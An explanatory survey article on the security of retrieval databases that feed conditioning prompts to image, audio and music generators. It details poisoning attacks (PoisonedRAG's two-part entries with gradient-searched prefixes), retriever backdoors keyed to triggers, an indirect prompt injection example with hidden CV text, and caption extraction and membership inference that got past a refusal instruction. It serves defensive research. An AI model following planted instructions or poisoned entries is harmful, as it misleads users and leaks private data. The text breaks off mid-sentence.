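# Security of retrieval databases that feed conditioning prompts to generative models

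## How do retrieved captions and images come to control a generative model?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches an external database for material that resembles the user's request and passes that material to the model along with the request. This retrieval database may hold text passages, pictures, recordings, or captions of the pictures and recordings. RAG first became popular in language models, and developers have since applied it to image, audio and music generators.

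Developers pair generative models with retrieval databases mostly for practical reasons. A model that can draw on a database need not hold everything in its parameters (the numbers that training fixes), so it can be smaller and cheaper to train, and its operator can often update it by replacing the database instead of retraining it. This also makes the database a security concern. Input that steers a model's output is called conditioning, and in these systems part of it comes from a database that the user did not write and may never see. Anyone who can write to that database can influence the output without changing the request or the model, as researchers have shown with poisoned music captions and planted images. The extent of this influence depends on how retrieved items normally enter the generator.

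### From the request to the top-k

The search uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers, often several hundred long, that represent texts, images or sounds so that similar items lie close together. When an operator builds the database, a neural network called an encoder turns every entry into an embedding, and the system stores the embeddings in an index. When a request arrives, an encoder turns it into an embedding too. The search component, called the retriever, then scores the stored entries against the request.

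The usual score is cosine similarity. For a request with embedding $e_q$ and a database entry with embedding $e_c$ it is

$$\cos(e_q, e_c) = \frac{e_q \cdot e_c}{\lVert e_q\rVert\,\lVert e_c\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The denominator divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means the opposite direction. If embeddings had only two numbers and the request were (0.8, 0.6), an entry at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and an entry at (0.6, −0.8) would score 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The retriever sorts the entries by score and returns the k highest, called the top-k. Most of the systems below use a k of four or five.

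The score does not depend on anything else, including who wrote an entry, when it was added, or whether its caption describes the recording correctly.

A comparison of this kind only makes sense if both embeddings live in the same space, which is no trivial matter when one item is a sentence and the other a photograph. CLIP, a model from 2021, solves the problem for text and images through contrastive training on pairs of pictures and captions. Fang, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Retrievals Can Be Detrimental*, write out the loss that keeps the two sides aligned. For a batch of N matching pairs, with image embeddings $e_{v_i}$ and text embeddings $e_{t_i}$,

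$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{S(e_{v_i},e_{t_i})}{\sum_{j} S(e_{v_i},e_{t_j})} \;-\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{S(e_{v_j},e_{t_j})}{\sum_{i} S(e_{v_i},e_{t_j})}, \qquad S(a,b)=\exp\!\big(\cos(a,b)/\tau\big)$$

For each image, the first fraction measures the share of its total similarity to all the captions in the batch that falls on its own caption. The second does the same for each caption across the images. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss penalizes mismatched pairs with high similarity. Lowering L during training pulls matching pairs together and pushes the rest apart. CLAP applies the same method to sound, training on pairs of recordings and descriptions to place both in one space. At least two separately trained models are called CLAP. The standard search design encodes the text query and the audio entries into a joint space. *GD-Retriever* (Guinot, Quinton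 and Fazekas, 2025) instead uses a diffusion model to generate the query directly in the audio space.

Whether an entry is retrieved depends on which parts of it the retriever compares. *Mental Damage* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a music system in which CLAP ranks entries by comparing the text of the request with their captions, without using the recordings. The wording of a caption alone therefore determines whether it reaches the top-k. SmallCap, an image-captioning system, compares an image with captions. Retrieval-augmented image generators typically compare a text request with stored images.

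Researchers also use CLAP to measure how well the finished music fits the request, by embedding both and reporting the cosine between them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Music Generation via Structured Captions and Interpretable Evaluation*, checked this measure against human preferences, using rank correlations where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. On their own set of 600 clips, they found correlations of 0.165 for general listeners and 0.211 for professional musicians. The correlation on a public benchmark was 0.235. They were promoting a rival metric, which scored 0.421, 0.414 and 0.248, but even with some allowance for that, a shift in CLAP similarity is only weak evidence of what a listener would notice.

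### Three routes into the generator

The simplest way to give a generator the top-k retrieved captions is to join them to the user's words in one longer prompt. *SMALLCAP* (Ramos, Martins and colleagues, 2022) does this with a fixed template that introduces the retrieved captions as descriptions of similar images, lists them, and then begins a sentence about the new image for a language model (GPT-2) to complete. The template labels the captions as examples, but that label is only more text in the same prompt, and whether the model treats the captions as hints or as content depends on its training.

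A more elaborate route runs through a language model that rewrites the request. *In-Context Prompt Editing For Conditional Audio Generation* (2023) gives the rewriter's input as

$$\tilde{x} = [\,I,\; C,\; x_u\,]$$

where $x_u$ is the user's prompt, $I$ an instruction, and $C = \{c_1, \dots, c_k\}$ a set of retrieved captions that serve as demonstrations. The captions come from the prompts on which the audio model trained. Users do not write the way training captions do, and the edit moves their prompts closer to the text the model knows. Video has the same technique: *The Devil Is in the Prompts* retrieves guidance for text-to-video prompts on the ground that plain rewriting by a language model ignores the vocabulary and sentence structure that the generator responds to. Joining and rewriting are both forms of prompt augmentation, the enrichment of a short request with retrieved captions,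 but they treat the captions differently. A rewriter may drop a caption's details, soften them or blend several captions into one description. It also erases their origin, because the final prompt is a single smooth text in which the user's words and the database's words no longer stand apart.

The remaining route does without text. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. In the retrieval-augmented version, the top-k are images, and their embeddings go into every one of these steps. Fang and colleagues give the design that Blattmann and colleagues proposed in 2022 as

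$$p_\theta\big(x_{t-1} \,\big|\, x_t,\; q,\; \xi_k(\phi_w(q), \mathcal{D})\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image at step t (strictly, a compressed representation of it), and $x_{t-1}$ is the slightly cleaner one that follows. θ denotes the parameters of the diffusion model, and q is the user's request. $\mathcal{D}$ is the database of images, $\phi_w$ is the retriever with its own parameters w, and $\xi_k$ is the operation that picks the k images closest to the request. The expression gives the probability of the next state of the image, given its present state, the request and the retrieved images. The request enters it twice, once directly and once through the choice of images. Some versions condition on the retrieved images alone, as Fang and colleagues note. In those versions, the request affects the picture only by determining which images are retrieved from the database.

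The embeddings get into the network through cross-attention layers, which compute

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The rows of Q come from the image being generated, and the rows of K and V come from the conditioning embeddings; d is the length of each row of Q and K. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how relevant each conditioning item is to each part of the image, the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer mixes the rows of V in those proportions. If the request and k retrieved images are in the same list, more weight on the retrieved images therefore leaves less for the request. The request's share is not necessarily 1/(k + 1), because training determines how the weight is divided.

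KNN-Diffusion later used this scheme to edit images and change their style, and Re-Imagen extended the database to image-text pairs. Sound generators use the scheme too. Zhao and Kou (2024) condition a music diffusion model on both the text prompt and a retrieved melody, and two text-to-audio systems, one using diffusion and the other a related technique called flow matching, use retrieved material during generation. *Feedback-driven Retrieval-augmented Audio Generation* (2025) objects that such designs need a dedicated model trained from scratch and must be retrained whenever the database changes. It instead keeps an existing generator and uses an audio language model to check the first result for missing sounds, which the system then adds using retrieved examples.

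### "Calm music for studying"

Retrieved captions supply details that a user's request leaves out. For example, someone who asks a text-to-music service for calm music for studying gives a mood and a purpose, but not the tempo, instruments, loudness or density of the arrangement. Most people without musical training would not think to mention these.

Wen and colleagues use MusicCaps as their database, a public collection of 5,521 short YouTube clips, each with a free-text description. CLAP embeds the request and ranks the descriptions by cosine similarity, and by default the system passes the five best to the prompt augmentation step. These descriptions resemble the request because they mention calm, relaxation or background listening, or describe music that people associate with those words. They also include whatever else their writers noted about the recordings. The augmentation step either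 joins the descriptions to the request or has a language model rewrite the request. Wen and colleagues' example of a rewritten prompt describes a slow, piano-led ambient track with soft dynamics, a sparse arrangement, a warm background texture, little rhythmic activity and no abrupt sounds. MusicGen, a music model from Meta, would turn such a prompt into audio.

The conditioning prompt keeps little of the user's original request, and the retrieved captions determine most of how the music will sound. "Calm" becomes soft dynamics and the absence of abrupt sounds. "Studying" is dropped because it names a use and has no sound of its own. The piano is new. If the five nearest captions had described nylon-string guitars, the same request could have produced a guitar piece, and the user would have had no reason to object because the request left the choice open.

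### Why the added words weigh so much

Retrieved captions control the output partly because requests leave so much unspecified. Thousands of quite different recordings would satisfy a request for calm study music. The captions determine which one the model generates, a choice that would otherwise depend on the model's default tendencies.

Wen and colleagues also claim that music generators respond more reliably to concrete acoustic descriptors than to statements of purpose. They argue that caption collections are full of words for tempo, timbre and reverberation, whereas any single purpose occurs rarely and corresponds to many kinds of music. A model trained on thousands of captions containing "slow tempo", always paired with slow music, learns a firm association between the two. This is plausible, but they infer it from other people's work (a survey of audio captioning and a paper on genre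 classification), and their own experiments do not compare the two kinds of prompt.

Wu and colleagues' experiments come closer to a test, although they involve no retrieval. The team fine-tuned a music model on captions with fixed fields for genre, mood, energy, key, tempo, time signature, instruments, vocals and keywords. For each user prompt, a language model first copies into the fields only what the user stated, then fills the empty ones with musically compatible values. The team compared this with a version that left those fields empty and one that filled them with random values from the training data. They scored the results from 0 to 1 by breaking each prompt into yes-or-no questions about the music, having automatic systems answer them, and averaging the answers.

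| How the missing fields were handled | Question-based match | CLAP similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, free-form prompt | 0.689 | 0.320 |
| Fields left empty | 0.722 | 0.332 |
| Filled by a language model (Qwen3.5-35B) | 0.738 | 0.344 |
| Filled at random | 0.657 | 0.298 |

Adding sensible words that the user never wrote made the music fit the prompt better, while adding random ones made it fit worse than the original model's music did. Both versions scored 3.99 on an automatic rating of audio quality, so an operator who monitors only sound quality would miss the bad additions.

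Retrieval is one source of such additions, but direct evidence that it helps music generation is still thin. Gonzales and Rudzicz (2024) retrieved musical aspects from MusicCaps that were close in meaning to the user's prompt and added them to it. Ding, McFee and colleagues (2025) tested prompt rewriting in *Enhancing Text-to-Music Generation Through Retrieval-Augmented Prompt Rewrite*. Their participants started from novice prompts and picked useful terms from the MusicCaps captions that were most similar in text or sound. GPT-3.5 turned the selected terms into a short expert description, and the commercial model Stable Audio 2.0 generated the music. Listeners rated the results on musicality, production quality and preference, among other things. The rewrites improved the ratings significantly and did better overall than those of a language model fine-tuned for the task. The conference lists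 this as early research, and the abstract gives no effect sizes. People also chose which retrieved terms to use, whereas a fully automatic pipeline of the kind Wen and colleagues study has no human selection step. The safety of the human-assisted version therefore does not carry over to such a pipeline, even if the gain in quality does.

Some current systems do not use retrieval. ACE-Step 1.5 expands a short query into a detailed song plan with metadata, lyrics and a long caption, and Qwen-Music rewrites free-form prompts into structured tags and lyrics. According to Wu and colleagues, both rely on a language model's own knowledge for the detail. Nobody can insert a false description through a caption database in such a system, because it has none. As with retrieval, though, most of the acoustic instructions come from text that the user did not write.

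### How much of the output comes from the database

Captioning systems give the clearest measurements of how retrieved captions affect a model, because one can compare their output word by word with the text the retriever supplied. They produce descriptions from images or sound, the reverse of what a music generator does, but both use retrieved captions as part of a prompt.

SmallCap connects CLIP to GPT-2 and trains only the connecting layers, which have about 7 million parameters. Ramos and colleagues trained it on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and then replaced the database without changing the model. They measured the results with CIDEr, which scores agreement with captions that people wrote; higher is better. On VizWiz, a set of pictures with captions for people with impaired vision, the score rose from 34.5 with COCO captions in the database to 47.7 with VizWiz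 captions. It rose from 52.2 to 55.4 on Flickr30k and from 23.3 to 29.2 on a set of video frames. With the new databases, SmallCap also described a girl's tutu and named the brand on a can of broth, using words that came from the database and do not occur in the COCO training captions.

Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found the same with sound in *RECAP*, which uses CLAP to retrieve the four captions closest to a recording and places them in a prompt for GPT-2. A model trained on the AudioCaps sound collection and tested on another, Clotho, had a CIDEr score of 0.195 when its database held AudioCaps captions and 0.332 when it held Clotho captions (on a scale a hundred times smaller than the earlier scores). For a model trained on Clotho and tested on AudioCaps, the matching change of database raised the score from 0.191 to 0.359. A larger database of more than 600,000 captions gave almost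 the same scores, so what mattered was whether the database contained suitable captions.

Ramos and colleagues trained a version of SmallCap on blank images, so that it could draw only on the retrieved captions, and the score fell to 90.1. They rightly concluded that the full model uses the image. But the blank-image version still scored about three quarters as high as the intact GPT-2 version, which reached 116.4 on the same validation set in *Understanding Retrieval Robustness for Retrieval-Augmented Image Captioning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024). This comparison somewhat overstates what the captions contribute on their own, because the retriever used the real image to find them.

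Li and colleagues tested the effect of wrong captions by replacing SmallCap's top four retrieved captions with captions from another, randomly chosen image. In the version that uses OPT, a newer language model, the score dropped from 120.1 to 70.1, well below that of a model without retrieval. Shuffling or reversing the order of the correct captions changed the score by no more than a point.

They then tested whether the model copied words from the retrieved captions. They gave it three captions at a time and defined a majority word as one that appears in more than half of them, excluding common function words. Majority words appeared in the output 86.47% of the time when two captions fitted the image and one did not, and 20.84% of the time when only one fitted. The second figure is the better evidence of copying, because in about a fifth of cases the model reproduced words from descriptions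 of a different image. The first does not prove copying, because words shared by two fitting captions are probably true of the picture, and a model that ignored the captions would often produce them too. Integrated gradients, a method that traces each output word back to the inputs, also showed that majority words had more influence than the other words in the captions.

The model probably learns to copy majority words during training. With four captions per image, majority words appeared in the human reference caption in 99.2% of the training examples, so copying them is almost always right. Li and colleagues tried to reduce this copying by drawing the training captions at random from the seven best instead of always taking the top ones. This raised the score under random captions from 73.2 to 98.9 with one retrieved caption, but only from 70.1 to 73.1 with four, the number SmallCap normally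 uses.

These results come from one captioning model, and the misleading captions were irrelevant by chance, not written to mislead. The percentages are also hard to apply to music, because SmallCap has a picture that contradicts a bad caption, which presumably helps explain the low figure of 20.84%. A text-to-music generator has only a few words about calm and studying, with no picture to check the captions against. It may well follow its captions more closely as a result, but the captioning experiments cannot establish this.

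Ramos and colleagues also traced the sources of captions retrieved from a database that combined the target collection's own captions, other human-written text, and captions gathered automatically from the web. Most came from the web, especially for pictures of things absent from SmallCap's training data.

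## Where does the trust boundary lie, and what can cross it?

The people who wrote the web captions in SmallCap's database had no part in building the system, yet their words went into the same prompt as everything else. Security engineers call the point where data from a less trusted source enters a component that acts on it a trust boundary. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, compares it to a line drawn through a program. Data on one side is untrusted, data on the other is assumed to be safe, and validation checks let data cross. The catalogue lists mixing trusted and untrusted data in one structure as a weakness.

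A prompt that joins a user's request to retrieved captions is a mixture of this kind. Developers expect trouble from users, so they filter what users type. *RAG security* (Schneider, 2026) describes security teams that spend hours on such filters and then let documents into the database unexamined because they regard them as internal data. This is one consultant's impression, but it is plausible because a filter can inspect a user's request as it arrives from outside, while a retrieved caption comes from the operator's own index, even though a stranger may have written it years earlier.

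*TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that FAISS, a common library for searching embeddings, does not record who owns an entry or who may write one. The surrounding system therefore has to track ownership and control write access. If it does not, outside text crosses the trust boundary when it becomes a database entry, and every later step treats it as the operator's own.

### Attack surfaces and defence layers

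*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 135 works by where an attacker acts (the surface, S) or a defender intervenes (the layer, L). Fifteen of the works are evaluations. The table shows how the other 120 divide.

| Stage | Attack surface | Attack papers | Defence layer | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retrieval | S1: poisoning the database | 42 | L1: integrity, provenance and repair of the database | 4 |
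| During retrieval | S2: manipulating the query, the ranking or the retriever | 5 | L2: hardening the retrieval step | 12 |
| After retrieval | S3: exploiting the retrieved text in the prompt | 1 | L3: isolating retrieved material, robust generation | 21 |
| From database to output | S4: extracting private content | 16 | L4: access control and confidentiality | 19 |

Xu and colleagues count each paper once, at the first point where its method acts. An attack that plants instructions in the database therefore counts under S1, even though the instructions only take effect after retrieval, which helps explain why S3 has only one paper. The same rule puts many defences against poisoned entries under L2 and L3, because they try to catch the entries after the retriever has found them. The 42 attacks and four defences in the top row therefore don't mean that 38 attacks have no defence, though few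 researchers have worked on keeping poisoned entries out of the database.

The survey also separates attacks on a fixed list of known requests from broader attacks, which try to influence any future request on a topic or to extract whatever the database holds. Of the 64 attack papers, 31 study broader attacks. Only two of the 56 defence papers address them, and both guard against leaks. The survey therefore lists no dedicated defence against poisoning that works across unforeseen requests. This gap matters for music databases because an attacker will seldom know the exact words a user will type. The counts are approximate, since a language model did most of the screening before experts chose the final set. The search also ended in April 2026, shortly before Wen and colleagues published their work on music captions.

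### Who can change what

The operator of a retrieval system chooses the retriever, the generator and the fixed instructions that surround each request, but the database's contents may come from editors, indexing services, third parties and staff, according to *DenialRAG* (2026). This leads to four kinds of attacker, who differ considerably in what they can access.

The weakest attacker is someone who contributes to a public source that the operator later collects. *ToxicRAG* (2026) lets this attacker add one document per targeted question. The attacker cannot delete or edit other entries, cannot tamper with the retriever, the generator or the request, and does not know which embedding model the system uses. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey, treats such insert-only access as the realistic case and assumes that the attacker also cannot read the database. These limits are slightly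 too strict for a wiki, where an editor can also rewrite an existing page before the operator collects it.

Such a contributor needs few entries, since the generator receives only the top-k. With k set to five, three matching entries make up a majority of the retrieved material, and five make up all of it. The main obstacle is getting entries into the database, because the operator may never collect that source or may discard the entry. *ToxicRAG* does not establish whether any particular system grants this access.

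An insider with write access can add entries directly, without waiting for a collector to pick them up. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (2024) gives the example of a false patient record entered into an existing medical database. Depending on their permissions, insiders may also alter or delete correct entries so that these no longer compete with false ones for a place in the top-k. They cannot change the retriever or the generator unless their job includes those.

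What insiders can see also matters. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) classifies attackers by whether they can inspect the models and stored embeddings, and whether they know part of the data. It defines an "insider" as someone who can inspect the models, so an employee who edits captions and knows the database but sees only the system's outputs would be an "aware observer" instead. An employee who also has the retriever's weights could calculate in advance whether a new entry will reach the top-k.

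Operators who download a ready-made database depend on its supplier, who chooses every entry and can omit correct ones and plant false ones. A supplier of data alone cannot change how the retriever scores the entries, what the generator does with them or what users ask. The supplier also loses control of the copy once the operator has it, unless the operator accepts updates. *TrojanRAG* (2024) describes a stronger attack, in which the attacker publishes poisoned texts together with a retriever trained to find them. Users download the package as a convenient way to update a language model's knowledge. The attacker needs no access to the language model.

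A supplier of the retriever controls the ranking but not the entries. Developers often download retrievers from public platforms such as Hugging Face, and *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) considers an attacker who uploads a compromised copy there and presents it as an improved model. Such a retriever can pass ordinary tests. In *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024), the compromised retriever returns normal results for ordinary requests and the attacker's passages for requests that contain a trigger. Those passages must already be in the database, so a malicious supplier also needs someone who can write to it.

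*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) includes an attack that works without planted passages. The attacker trains the retriever to minimize

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda L_{\text{trigger}}$$

Here $L_{\text{ordinary}}$ penalizes errors in ordinary searches, $L_{\text{trigger}}$ applies to requests with the trigger, and λ weights the trigger loss. The trigger loss has much the same form as the contrastive loss that trains CLIP, except that the attacker picks the matching item from the passages that the original retriever scored lowest. Training on it pushes irrelevant passages to the top and useful evidence out of the top-k. Because the promoted passages can be genuine, an operator who inspected the whole database might find nothing wrong. These attacks target retrievers for text and code. A music service that downloads a CLAP model relies on the model's publisher in the same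 way, but the attacks may not work as well on CLAP.

### Claims, instructions and descriptions

What a planted text can do also depends on its type. One type is a claim about the world, such as the year a company was founded. A language model may repeat the claim in an answer, but a careful operator can check it against other sources.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that a language model will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's language model to approve it. The article warns against comparing this attack to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely by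 sending the commands and the user's data separately. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whether a developer or a stranger wrote it. Marking the stranger's text as data makes an injection harder but doesn't rule it out.

A caption describes what one recording or picture contains. "Slow piano with soft strings" contains no instruction or claim about anything beyond the recording. The description may be wrong, but a music generator that receives only captions cannot detect the error. The new music may still fit the words perfectly, so a caption's accuracy does not affect its influence on the output.

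Comparing a caption with other entries does not establish whether it is accurate either. If four retrieved captions mention a piano and a fifth mentions distorted guitars, all five may be right, because they describe different recordings. By contrast, if five passages give five different founding dates for the same company, at least four are wrong.

Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not remove a caption's influence, because the caption would pass as data and the system would use it as intended. Separation would still help where a language model rewrites the request, since that model might follow an instruction hidden in a caption, but it would not protect against a caption that describes the wrong music.

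David C's main recommendation, to restrict what a system can do after it reads untrusted text, has the same limit. For example, a model that processes strangers' emails would have no access to sensitive tools. A music generator needs no such tools, so withholding them would not stop an attacker who wants to change the music. That attack uses only abilities the generator must have.

Image generators can respond strongly to descriptions even when instructions have almost no effect on them, which gives some support for treating the two separately. *ImageAuditor* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that text-to-image models largely ignore a request to describe the retrieved images, because they aren't trained to follow instructions. When the prompt instead contains a caption that fits the retrieved image, they tend to reproduce the image's content. The person making the request supplied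 the caption, so these experiments did not test poisoned captions.

### What the output reveals about the database

Data can also cross the boundary in the other direction, from the database into the output. The simplest leak reveals only that the database contains a particular item, which could show that a hospital holds a certain patient's scan. An attack that tries to find this out is called membership inference.

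Arzanipour and colleagues define privacy using a game. A referee tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a document from inside or outside the database. The attacker sends a request, sees the answer and the document, and guesses whether the document was in the database. Random guessing is right half the time, and the system is private if no feasible attacker does noticeably better.

One proposal is to add enough random noise to the retriever's scores before it picks the top-k. This is meant to make the retrieved set differentially private, so that the presence or absence of any one document hardly changes the probability of any result. The approach fails if the retriever returns actual documents, because it can never return a document that the database lacks. For presence to make hardly any difference, it must also almost never return that document when the database has it. The same is true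 of every other document, so the retriever would be useless. The protection has to come later, in the step that turns retrieved documents into an answer.

Al-Lawati and Wang (2026), in *Do Multimodal RAG Systems Leak Data?*, measured how much data leaks from systems that answer questions about images. CLIP finds the 20 stored images closest to the user's image, a second model (the reranker) narrows them to five, and a vision-language model receives those five with their captions. The attacker has an image and can only submit it with a question. Al-Lawati and Wang put half of their test images into the database and asked the system whether the submitted image matched a retrieved one.

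They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of stored images the attack found. A perfect score is 1. For unaltered images, F1 ranged from 0.893 to 0.993 across three models and four image collections. When they altered the stored copies in one of these collections, average F1 fell to between 0.60 and 0.96 depending on the change, and rotation protected the images best.

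For images that were in the database, they also asked the system for the stored caption. The table gives the share of captions it returned word for word and the share of cases in which the right image and caption were among the five passed to the model.

| Collection | Right pair among the five | Qwen2.5-VL | Cosmos-Reason1 | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions (web images) | 0.892 | 0.835 | 0.470 | 0.747 |
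| ROCOv2 (radiology) | 0.597 | 0.451 | 0.375 | 0.410 |
| Pokemon BLIP | 0.753 | 0.743 | 0.680 | 0.740 |
| MRAG-Bench | 0.823 | 0.801 | 0.701 | 0.761 |

The lower figures for radiology come largely from the reranker. In this test it compared the submitted image with the stored captions, and it often dropped the right pair because a medical caption may have little visible relation to its scan. Without the reranker, the right pair always reached the model, and Qwen2.5-VL's exact-match rate was 0.917 for web captions and 0.783 for radiology captions. The reranker therefore reduced leakage by making retrieval worse. Passing all 20 candidates to the model raised Qwen2.5-VL's radiology figure from 0.451 to 0.702 but lowered InternVL3.5's from 0.410 to 0.338, perhaps because InternVL3.5 had more captions to confuse.

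These databases were small, with about 2,500 images in the larger ones, and leakage fell when Al-Lawati and Wang enlarged the radiology database to 5,000 and 10,000 images. The models were also small by current standards, at seven or eight billion parameters. Still, the attack used plain questions with no optimization, and an instruction to refuse such questions had no effect on any of the three models. Al-Lawati and Wang then had five other language models screen the questions. GPT-5.2 and Llama Guard 4 flagged the request for a caption as unsafe, and GPT-5.1 flagged it as suspicious, but none of the five flagged the membership question, which reads like an ordinary request to compare pictures.

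Image generators are harder to probe, because the attacker can send only text and gets back only a picture. Zhang and colleagues designed ImageAuditor to help copyright holders find out whether a service has put their images in its database. The auditor's query combines a detailed caption of the auditor's image with a string of eight tokens. A search procedure adjusts the tokens until the embedding of the whole query is close to that of the image and far from those of 32 unrelated images. The auditor then measures how closely the generated picture resembles the original.

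For a given image and query, let $\rho$ be the probability that the system retrieves the image if the database has it. Let $F_{\text{hit}}$ and $F_{\text{miss}}$ be the distributions of the resemblance score with and without retrieval. An absent image can only miss, so its distribution is $F_0 = F_{\text{miss}}$. For an image in the database it is

$$F_1 = \rho F_{\text{hit}} + (1-\rho)F_{\text{miss}}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad F_1 - F_0 = \rho\,(F_{\text{hit}} - F_{\text{miss}})$$

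The auditor can tell the two cases apart only if the query retrieves the image and the image then visibly changes the result. A poisoned entry works only under the same two conditions.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a database of 259,057 images, with a generator that received one retrieved image at a time. They report AUROC, the probability that a random stored image scores higher than a random absent one; guessing gives 0.5. With four queries per image, AUROC was 0.91 for COCO photographs, 0.90 for pictures of dogs and 0.87 for paintings. Using captions alone lowered it to 0.72, 0.66 and 0.63, mainly because captions retrieved the right image much less often (53% of the time for COCO, against 96%). The default setup assumes the auditor knows which embedding model the service uses, which is reasonable because many services use public versions of CLIP. When the auditor used a weaker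 substitute model, AUROC was around 0.75.

The method for detecting stored images is accurate enough to raise suspicion but not to support an accusation. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of absent images, it finds 55% of the stored COCO images. If an artist checked 1,000 pictures and the service had stored ten of them, the method would flag five or six correctly and about 50 wrongly.

A dataset owner can get much firmer evidence by preparing before releasing the images. *ImageSentinel* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds synthetic "sentinel" images that match the style of the collection, each with a random six-letter sequence visible in the scene. The owner later asks a suspect service for a picture of those letters and compares the result with the sentinel. Few users would type such a sequence, and a generator without access to the sentinel is unlikely to produce a similar scene by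 chance.

The random letters also work on systems that search the database only when the generator cannot manage alone. They triggered a search every time, while ordinary descriptions triggered one 21.3% of the time with one generator and 39.0% with another. Once a search took place, the right sentinel ranked first 69.7% of the time with random letters and 58.3% with descriptions. It appeared in the top five more often with descriptions (83.7%) than with random letters (74.6%).

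On a database of 10,000 images, three queries gave an AUROC between 0.873 and 0.983, depending on the generator, and 20 queries gave 1.000 for all three generators. Invisible watermarks in the stored images did little better than guessing, because the generator does not copy its reference images closely enough to preserve the watermarks.

A sentinel is a planted database entry that a rare trigger retrieves. A dishonest database supplier could plant a harmful entry the same way, and ordinary use would give little sign of it. With the generator SDXL, adding the sentinels lowered the average CLIP similarity between generated and original images only from 0.776 to 0.772. With another generator, OmniGen, it fell more, from 0.751 to 0.727.

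An operator can weaken the sentinels by finding text in the stored images and painting over it. When Luo and colleagues tried this, AUROC with five queries fell from 0.99 to 0.62, and the owner needed 100 queries to raise it to 0.98. The quality of ordinary output barely changed, but painting over text also erases brand names and product labels, which some users of an image database will need.

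## What must a poisoned entry do to change the output?

A poisoned entry changes the output only if the retriever returns it for the targeted request and the generator then follows it over the other retrieved material and over what it learned in training. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formalized these two conditions for text systems, and later attacks build on them.

### The retrieval condition and the generation condition

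The attacker first chooses a question $Q_i$ and a false answer $R_i$, such as "Tim Cook" for the question of who runs OpenAI. The attacker then adds a set Γ of poisoned entries to the database D. Over M such questions, the goal is

$$\max_{\Gamma}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{LLM}(Q_i,\,E(Q_i;\,D\cup\Gamma))=R_i\big]$$

Here $E(Q_i; D\cup\Gamma)$ is the set of top-k entries retrieved for the question from the clean and poisoned entries together, and the bracket equals 1 if the model gives the false answer and 0 otherwise. The average is the attack success rate. The attacker cannot easily maximize this rate directly, because they see neither the database nor the inside of the language model. Zou and colleagues therefore ask what each poisoned entry P must achieve on its own.

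The retrieval condition requires P to be in the top-k. For a single poisoned entry, this means that fewer than k clean entries score higher:

$$\#\{c\in D:\ \mathrm{sim}(Q,c)>\mathrm{sim}(Q,P)\}<k$$

The generation condition requires the model to answer R when P is the only text it receives. The attacker tests P alone because the attacker doesn't know which other entries will be retrieved. An entry that works alone should be more likely to work alongside others, but it may still fail when four accurate passages accompany it.

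Zou and colleagues call both conditions necessary, which slightly overstates the second. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) examined "split-knowledge" attacks, in which the false answer depends on combining evidence from several planted passages. With Llama-3-8B, a small open model, 27 of 311 candidate cases produced the attacker's answer, and 23 of those were new errors caused by the planted text. A larger model produced no strict successes of this kind, though it remained vulnerable to ordinary poisoned passages. In practice, an attacker does best with entries that can each produce the false answer on their own.

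### One part for each condition

The two conditions can pull against each other. An exact copy of the question would rank first but contains no answer, while a persuasive false passage may use different words from the question and never reach the top-k. Zou and colleagues split the entry in two:

$$P = S \oplus I$$

A poisoned entry joins two texts, S and I, and the sign ⊕ marks the join. S is meant to get the whole entry retrieved, and I, the harmful part, has to make the model give the false answer.

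The attacker first uses a language model to write I, the passage that supports the false answer. In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote passages of about 30 words. The attacker then tested each passage by giving it to a model as its only context, and had GPT-4 try again if the model did not give the false answer. This took 1.2 to 2.7 attempts on average, depending on the question collection.

S depends on what the attacker knows. In the black-box version, the attacker can neither inspect the retriever nor send it test queries, so S is simply the question itself, on the reasoning that nothing resembles a question more than its own wording. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, perhaps because the operator uses a public model, and can search for something better:

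$$S=\arg\max_{S'}\ \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(S'\oplus I)\big)$$

The function $f_Q$ embeds the question, and $f_T$ embeds the database texts. The search starts from the copied question and swaps tokens one at a time where the retriever's gradients indicate that a swap will raise the score. The search took about 26 seconds per entry.

### Why a longer harmful part costs rank

An example with invented scores shows the tension. Suppose the system passes three entries to the model, and four clean entries score 0.80, 0.74, 0.70 and 0.62 for a ten-word question. The poisoned entry consists of a copy of the question followed by a harmful part. Suppose also that the embedding of the joined text is the average of the two parts' embeddings, weighted by their number of words. Real encoders are more complicated, but the simplification keeps the arithmetic visible. If w is the copied question's share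 of the words, c is the similarity between the harmful part and the question, and both parts have embeddings of length 1, then

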